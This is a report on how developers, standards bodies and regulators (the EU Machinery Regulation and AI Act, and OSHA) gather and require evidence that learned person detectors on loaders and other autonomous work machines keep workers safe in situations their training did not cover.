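Near misses happen more often than accidents, so developers can estimate the near-miss rate from fewer hours. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every injury. A limit of one injury in a million hours then corresponds to one near miss in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without a near miss would support that limit. But if the true ratio on a new site is 10 to 1, the same 30,000 hours support a limit of only one injury in 100,000 hours. For Bishop and colleagues, the major open question about such early indicators is how they relate to actual safety.

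Near misses are more dependable as a warning than as proof of safety. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) counts the failures of a safety barrier meant to disconnect an aircraft's learned perception system if that system goes wrong during taxiing. In one example, up to two barrier failures in ten taxi operations are acceptable. In another, the updated risk estimate exceeds the safety target, although no harm may have occurred. A site manager could act on such a result before anyone gets hurt.

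The records need to separate missed hazards from needless interventions. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from a log that lists failures without this distinction. In one of their calculations, after a single failure, an assessor who distinguished the two types needed about a thousand times as many further successes to restore confidence as one who did not.

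Field trials can also overlook silent failures. If a loader's detector misses a worker who then happens to step aside, the log shows nothing unusual. Developers need a second source, such as a laser scanner or a person reviewing the video, to discover the near miss.

### Running the software without control

Developers can also install the software on a machine that a person drives and record what the software would have done. This is often called shadow mode. The software does not control the machine, so testing adds little danger. The trial also takes place in real mud and dust, with the actual crew.

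A field trial can accumulate encounters with people faster than operating hours. A loader that passes ten people an hour has 3,000 encounters in 300 hours, although many will be with the same few workers in the same light. A hundred loaders working 2,000 hours a year each would need 15 years to reach 3 million hours.

Someone must also decide whether each output was right. Salako and Muhammad recommend setting the rule for this in advance and applying it independently of the software's own score. If a driver continues and nearly hits someone, the recording shows that the software should have intervened. If the driver brakes, a safe outcome doesn't show whether braking was necessary. The developers then have to use a model to reconstruct what would have happened if the driver had continued, and the reconstruction can be wrong.

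This kind of trial suits detectors better than policies. A human driver keeps correcting the machine's course, so a policy's steering errors cannot compound. People may also behave differently once they know no one is driving.

### Counting new kinds of event

A developer who logs unusual events during a trial can use the Good-Turing estimate described earlier to judge how likely the next unusual event is to be of a new kind. Testing could continue until that probability falls below a chosen value.

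Suppose unusual events happen once every ten hours, 2% of them are of a new kind, and one in 100 of those new events leads to a dangerous failure. New kinds of event would then cause one dangerous failure every 50,000 hours. To reduce this to one every million hours, the developer would have to continue the trial until only 0.1% of unusual events were new, which would take at least 1,000 recorded events and about 10,000 hours of operation.

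This is far less than 3 million hours, but the figure of one in 100 is an assumption, and the log contains too few new events to confirm it. The total also leaves out failures in familiar situations and events that nobody noticed. Counting new events is therefore a good way to decide that testing must continue, but it is less reliable for deciding when to stop.

### Release in stages

All of these methods leave some uncertainty that only wider use can remove. Koopman and Wagner (2020) write in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* that developers need large-scale operation to become confident, but cannot justify it until they are. The two propose basing the decision to deploy on a combination of engineering rigour, validation, feedback after release and safety culture.

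Companies usually start with a few machines and add more if nothing goes wrong. Robotaxi companies expand city by city, and Waymo had opened its service to the public in ten US cities by early 2026 (Liu, Boyd and colleagues, 2026, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*). Other companies begin in one controlled place. Caterpillar (2025) reported that its driverless trucks had hauled a million tons at a single Virginia quarry, though tonnage does not show how often the trucks encountered people.

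Bishop and colleagues calculated how fast a fleet can grow. If machines enter service at a constant rate, total operating time grows with the square of calendar time. With k = 5, the fleet can safely add five times its past operating time, for a total of six times. It reaches that total after √6 ≈ 2.45 times the elapsed period, so one year without mishaps justifies about 1.45 more years, compared with five for a fleet of constant size.

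In one example, five vehicles operate for two years, after which the manufacturer adds ten a month. The period for which there is 95% confidence immediately falls to 10 months. If the manufacturer instead adds three a month for the first year, the period never falls below 15.4 months during the expansion. The calculation assumes that the new machines do the same work in the same conditions. This is reasonable for more trucks in one mine, but much less so for loaders sent to new building sites.

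Bedrock Robotics, a US company that fits excavators with a learned control system, is a recent example of staged release. In November 2025 it completed a large excavation project under human supervision on a 130-acre manufacturing site, according to its February funding announcement (Bedrock Robotics, 2026). In August 2026, after a year of supervised testing on active sites, the company announced that its excavators were working fully autonomously on customers' sites, including a water treatment plant in Nevada and a large earthmoving project in Texas. Xataka's *Una empresa está creando el Tesla de las excavadoras* reports that a person still oversees the work and can intervene, and that the machine stops if someone comes too close.

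The company says it trained the system over tens of thousands of hours in the field. Training hours are not test hours, but even 30,000 hours of operating the current software without a dangerous failure would only support the claim that such failures happen less than once every 10,000 hours on average. Supervised operation is also weaker evidence than unsupervised operation, because the supervisors may have prevented accidents. The number of times they had to intervene, and how often a person was near the machine when they did, would be more informative than the total hours.

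## What do standards and laws require before deployment?

Few rules for work machines require evidence about situations missing from the training data. Most set reliability targets for the machine's parts, or require a risk assessment and let the manufacturer choose the tests. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring this evidence, but similar requirements may not apply to machinery until August 2028.

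Standards are voluntary for manufacturers unless a law or contract requires them. In the EU, a product that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

### Functional safety and random faults

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with whether protective functions work when needed. ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine control systems, sets out five performance levels.

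| Performance level | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|
| a | 10,000 to 100,000 hours |
| b | 100,000 to about 330,000 hours |
| c | about 330,000 to 1 million hours |
| d | 1 million to 10 million hours |
| e | 10 million to 100 million hours |

Designers choose the level based on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and how likely they are to get out of the way. They then calculate whether the hardware reaches it. Suppose a relay that cuts the power sticks once in 100,000 hours on average. The designers put two in series, and the machine checks both at the start of every eight-hour shift. Protection fails only if both stick during the same shift. The probability of that is (8/100,000)² per shift, or about once in 1.25 billion hours. Heat or vibration could damage both relays at once, so designers also have to allow for common causes of failure.

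This works because relays wear out more or less at random, and engineers can measure how often they fail by testing thousands of them. But a detector that misses a kneeling worker has no broken part, so a self-test at the start of the shift finds nothing wrong, and a second copy of the detector misses the same worker when given the same image.

Functional safety standards classify design mistakes, including software bugs, as systematic failures. Nobody can reliably calculate how often these occur, so the standards instead require a careful process with a written specification, reviews, and tests against each requirement. A learned detector fits this process badly because a reviewer cannot check its millions of fitted numbers one by one against a requirement such as "detect every person".

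A camera system could therefore have electronics that reach level d and still protect workers poorly. Suppose a loader passes ten people an hour, one in 100 of them is in its path, and the detector misses 0.1% of people. The rate of dangerous misses is 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 per hour, or one every 10,000 hours. That is at least 100 times the rate level d allows.

### Known and unknown scenarios

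Carmakers faced this problem early, because a driver-assistance system can cause a crash even when every component works as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It divides scenarios into four areas, which can be illustrated with a loader.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A standing worker in daylight, whom the detector finds | A worker kneeling at dusk, after a test has revealed the weakness |
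| **Unknown** | A worker kneeling in rain, whom the detector would find although nobody has checked | A worker behind a sheet of reflective insulation, before anyone has thought of it |

Developers first search for unknown hazardous scenarios. They then improve the system or restrict its use until the hazardous scenarios they know of are acceptably safe. Finally, they have to argue that the risk from the remaining unknown scenarios is low enough.

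"Unknown" here means unknown to the developers, which can differ from being absent from the training data. Developers may know that people kneel but have no training pictures of anyone kneeling. They may also have trained the detector on a hundred pictures of people under tarpaulins without checking whether it finds such people.

ISO 21448 requires a search for situations that nobody anticipated, though developers choose the methods and the target. A loader manufacturer can use the same approach, but the standard was written for cars and lorries.

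### Robots, farm machines and mines

The current version of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, was published in 2025 and specifies how reliable safety functions must be. Its separation formula assumes that the sensors detect everyone, which is reasonable for a light curtain around a robot cell but not for a learned detector. The standard has no procedure for testing whether a detector recognizes people unlike those in its training data.

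ISO 18497, which covers automated farm machines, has had four parts since 2024, covering general design, protection against hitting obstacles, the zones where autonomous machines operate, and verification and validation. The standard is closer to what a fruit picker needs because it treats detection as something to test separately. But a test with specified obstacles mainly shows how well a machine detects those obstacles.

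ISO 17757 (second edition, 2019) covers autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. It addresses perception, but also relies on controlling who enters the area where the machines operate. Such access control suits a gated open-pit mine better than a building site where bricklayers work beside the loader.

Other documents cover AI in safety functions of any kind. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards can be applied to the first class. The second needs additional methods to cover what those standards cannot, and no adequate methods are known for the third. A deep network that detects people would fit the second class at best. The report only gives guidance, but a planned series of technical specifications, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to add requirements. Those requirements would bind a manufacturer only if a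 law or a customer demanded compliance.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, new machinery sold in the EU must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. Its preamble gives construction sites as an example of unstructured environments where newer machines may operate (European Union, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery*, 2023). The regulation excludes farm tractors that have their own EU approval rules but covers machinery mounted on them.

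Several of its requirements bear on unfamiliar situations:

- Autonomous mobile machines must work in a protected enclosure, have devices intended to detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk assessment.
- Where a machine has a remote supervisor, it must alert that person to unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention.
- Errors in the control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
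- If sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and the data, testing and validation behind it.

Taken literally, the second requirement is very demanding. A loader can't alert its supervisor to a worker it has missed unless it registers the miss, and current OOD detectors would catch only some of these cases. The third is even stricter, because every known person detector makes errors. However, if the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, the regulation requires the manufacturer to come as close to it as possible. It sets no minimum recall and doesn't list postures or light levels to test.

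The fourth requirement could reveal the most about training. If nearly all the training images showed people standing, for example, an inspector could see that from the file. But the requirement calls only for a description, and the manufacturer decides which tests to describe.

A notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, must examine any safety function with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". This phrase clearly covers a detector that keeps learning on site. It is less clear whether it covers most person detectors, whose parameters stay fixed after training.

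Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that it does, even for "frozen" systems, because they acquired their behaviour through training. The company would gain business from this reading. The regulation also has rules on changes that a machine makes to its settings during a "learning phase", which suggests that legislators were thinking at least partly of systems that continue to learn. The likely consequences of each reading follow.

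| How the detector reaches the buyer | If it counts as self-evolving | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sold separately as a protective device | A notified body must assess it | The manufacturer can assess it alone if harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and it applies them fully |
| Built into the loader by its manufacturer | A notified body must assess the detection system | The manufacturer can probably assess it alone |

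The official guide to the regulation will not be legally binding, but it might settle the question in practice. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the group writing the official guide had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions by October 2026. The draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) also record participants' concern that existing standards cover the AI requirements only partly. Some manufacturers that hoped to assess their own detectors may therefore need a notified body.

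### The AI Act and its new dates

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has more specific rules about data. It requires training and test data for systems it classes as high-risk to be sufficiently representative and to take account of the setting where the system will be used. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. For the loader, that should mean recording that few images show people kneeling at dusk and addressing the shortage. The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently", so two manufacturers could still test very differently.

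In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the direct scope of these rules. The European Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The AI Act itself applies to high-risk systems in other regulated products from the same date. It applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses it lists separately, which include software that evaluates workers' performance.

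Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the change on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. They imagine a forklift whose software fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, with no record to show why. They fear that the replacement rules will be weaker and that workers will have no AI-specific protection for two years.

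The first fear is reasonable, since nobody has seen the final rules. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe, also concludes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. The second fear needs qualification, because the postponement delays the rules for AI in products by only one year from the original date of August 2027, and it affects other products as well as machinery. The Machinery Regulation will also require certain autonomous systems to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. But the record is only for showing the authorities that the machine complies, so injured workers and safety representatives get no right to see it.

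The Omnibus also narrows the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A system now counts only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and software meant solely to assist the user does not count. A supplier might therefore sell a rear camera with person detection as a convenience for the driver, even though the crew behind the loader relies on it for protection.

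### Employers' duties in the United States

US federal law puts most of the responsibility on the employer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specific to robots. It relies partly on the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm. To enforce the clause, OSHA has to show that the employer or the industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible remedy existed.

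The clause is a poor fit for unfamiliar situations, because a weakness that nobody has discovered is hard to call recognised. Published tests can make such weaknesses known. Now that researchers have measured how often detectors miss kneeling people, an employer who relies on a camera alone will find it harder to claim not to have known about the problem. But the clause does not require anyone to run such a test before a machine starts work.

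More specific rules can also fail to address detection failures. OSHA's construction rules allow an earth-moving machine with an obstructed rear view to reverse only if it has an audible alarm or a person signals that the way is clear. The alarm is a useful backup because it still works when the detector misses someone, but a loader can satisfy this rule even if its detector misses every kneeling worker. Mines come under a different agency, and Congress has long barred OSHA from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees.

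NIOSH can advise employers but cannot regulate them. *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (Sadowski and Howard, 2025) lists independent audits, certification and safety cases as options for managing AI risks, but sets no minimum test. It also distinguishes controls that an employer can apply from those that only the software's developer can. For example, a contractor can keep people out from behind a loader at dusk but cannot retrain the software that detects them.

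### A safety case for the kneeling worker

A safety case can bring together evidence about unfamiliar situations even where no rule specifies the tests. Researchers at the University of York have published two free methods for building one. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers the learned component in six stages: defining its role in safety, setting its requirements, managing data, training, verification and deployment. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers the whole machine, and one of its eight stages concerns what happens when the machine leaves its operating domain.

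Hodge and colleagues, also at York, describe such a process, in which developers keep the verification data separate from the training data and independent testers include examples meant to find the model's limits. After deployment, the machine logs any violation of its safety requirements, since one violation may invalidate the safety argument.

A short example, with invented figures, might look like this:

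- **Claim:** The loader stops before it reaches a stationary person kneeling behind it at dusk, on any site within its operating domain.
- **Evidence about stopping:** The loader reverses at no more than 2 m/s. On the most slippery ground it may work on, it stops within 3 metres of detecting someone.
- **Evidence about detection:** Independent testers filmed 600 kneeling workers at dusk on 30 sites that were absent from the training data. The detector recognised 598 of them at 6 metres or more.
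- **Evidence about backup:** A laser scanner stops the loader for anything that crosses its beam within 4 metres.

If the 600 results are independent, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. A reviewer could object that the results are not independent. If both missed workers were at the same site, where the crew wore dark rain capes, then the testers found a problem at one site in 30, and the 95% upper bound on the share of all sites with that problem is about 15%.

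The developers could answer by testing the capes at more sites or by relying more on the scanner. The reviewer would then ask how high the scanner's beam is. If it passes 40 centimetres above the ground, it should hit a kneeling worker but would miss someone lying flat. The claim does not cover that person, so the developers need either another claim with its own evidence or a way to keep people from lying there. They also need to establish what the loader does after dusk. For example, a light meter could stop it when the light falls below the lowest level tested.

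A safety case makes such gaps easier to find, but the developer writes it and has a reason to prefer favourable evidence. Its value depends on whether the reviewer is independent and expert enough to reject it.

### Binding tests or flexible ones

One argument for binding tests is that the workers at risk rarely choose the machine. A manufacturer that tests only with standing people in daylight saves money and can advertise a higher recall than a competitor that tests with people kneeling at dusk. A legal minimum would remove that advantage and let buyers compare products. Ståhl and Romani add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create protections the law does not guarantee.

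The main argument against a fixed test is that developers can train for it. A draft of the first edition of ISO 18497 specified a barrel-shaped obstacle that autonomous farm machines had to detect. In *Using Deep Learning to Challenge Safety Standard for Highly Autonomous Machines in Agriculture*, Steen, Christiansen and colleagues (2016) trained a network to find it. The network's barrel detections were correct 99.9% of the time in row crops and 90.8% in grass, but it did not detect people in the same images. They built it to demonstrate this problem, but a developer under commercial pressure could accidentally build a system with a milder form of it. The British live detection test for farm robots, which leaves out kneeling people, would have a similar weakness if it were used as a legal minimum.

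About 98% of companies in the EU machinery sector are small or medium-sized, according to the Machinery Regulation's preamble, and few of them could afford to film crews on 30 building sites. Detailed rules also take time to write, and the EU postponed its high-risk requirements partly because the supporting standards were late. In *You vs. the Robot Factory* (2025), Sadowski argues that safety professionals can assess these systems with established methods and press software suppliers for safer designs without waiting for regulation.

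These objections apply more to a fixed list of test objects than to binding requirements in general. A law could require every manufacturer of a learned person detector to have independent testers test it on sites absent from the training data. The manufacturer would also have to publish recall separately for people who are standing, kneeling, lying down and partly hidden, with the number of people in each group. The risk assessment would determine which other situations to test. Test bodies could share the cost by keeping a common collection of recordings, as long as they withheld it from developers and regularly added new sites.
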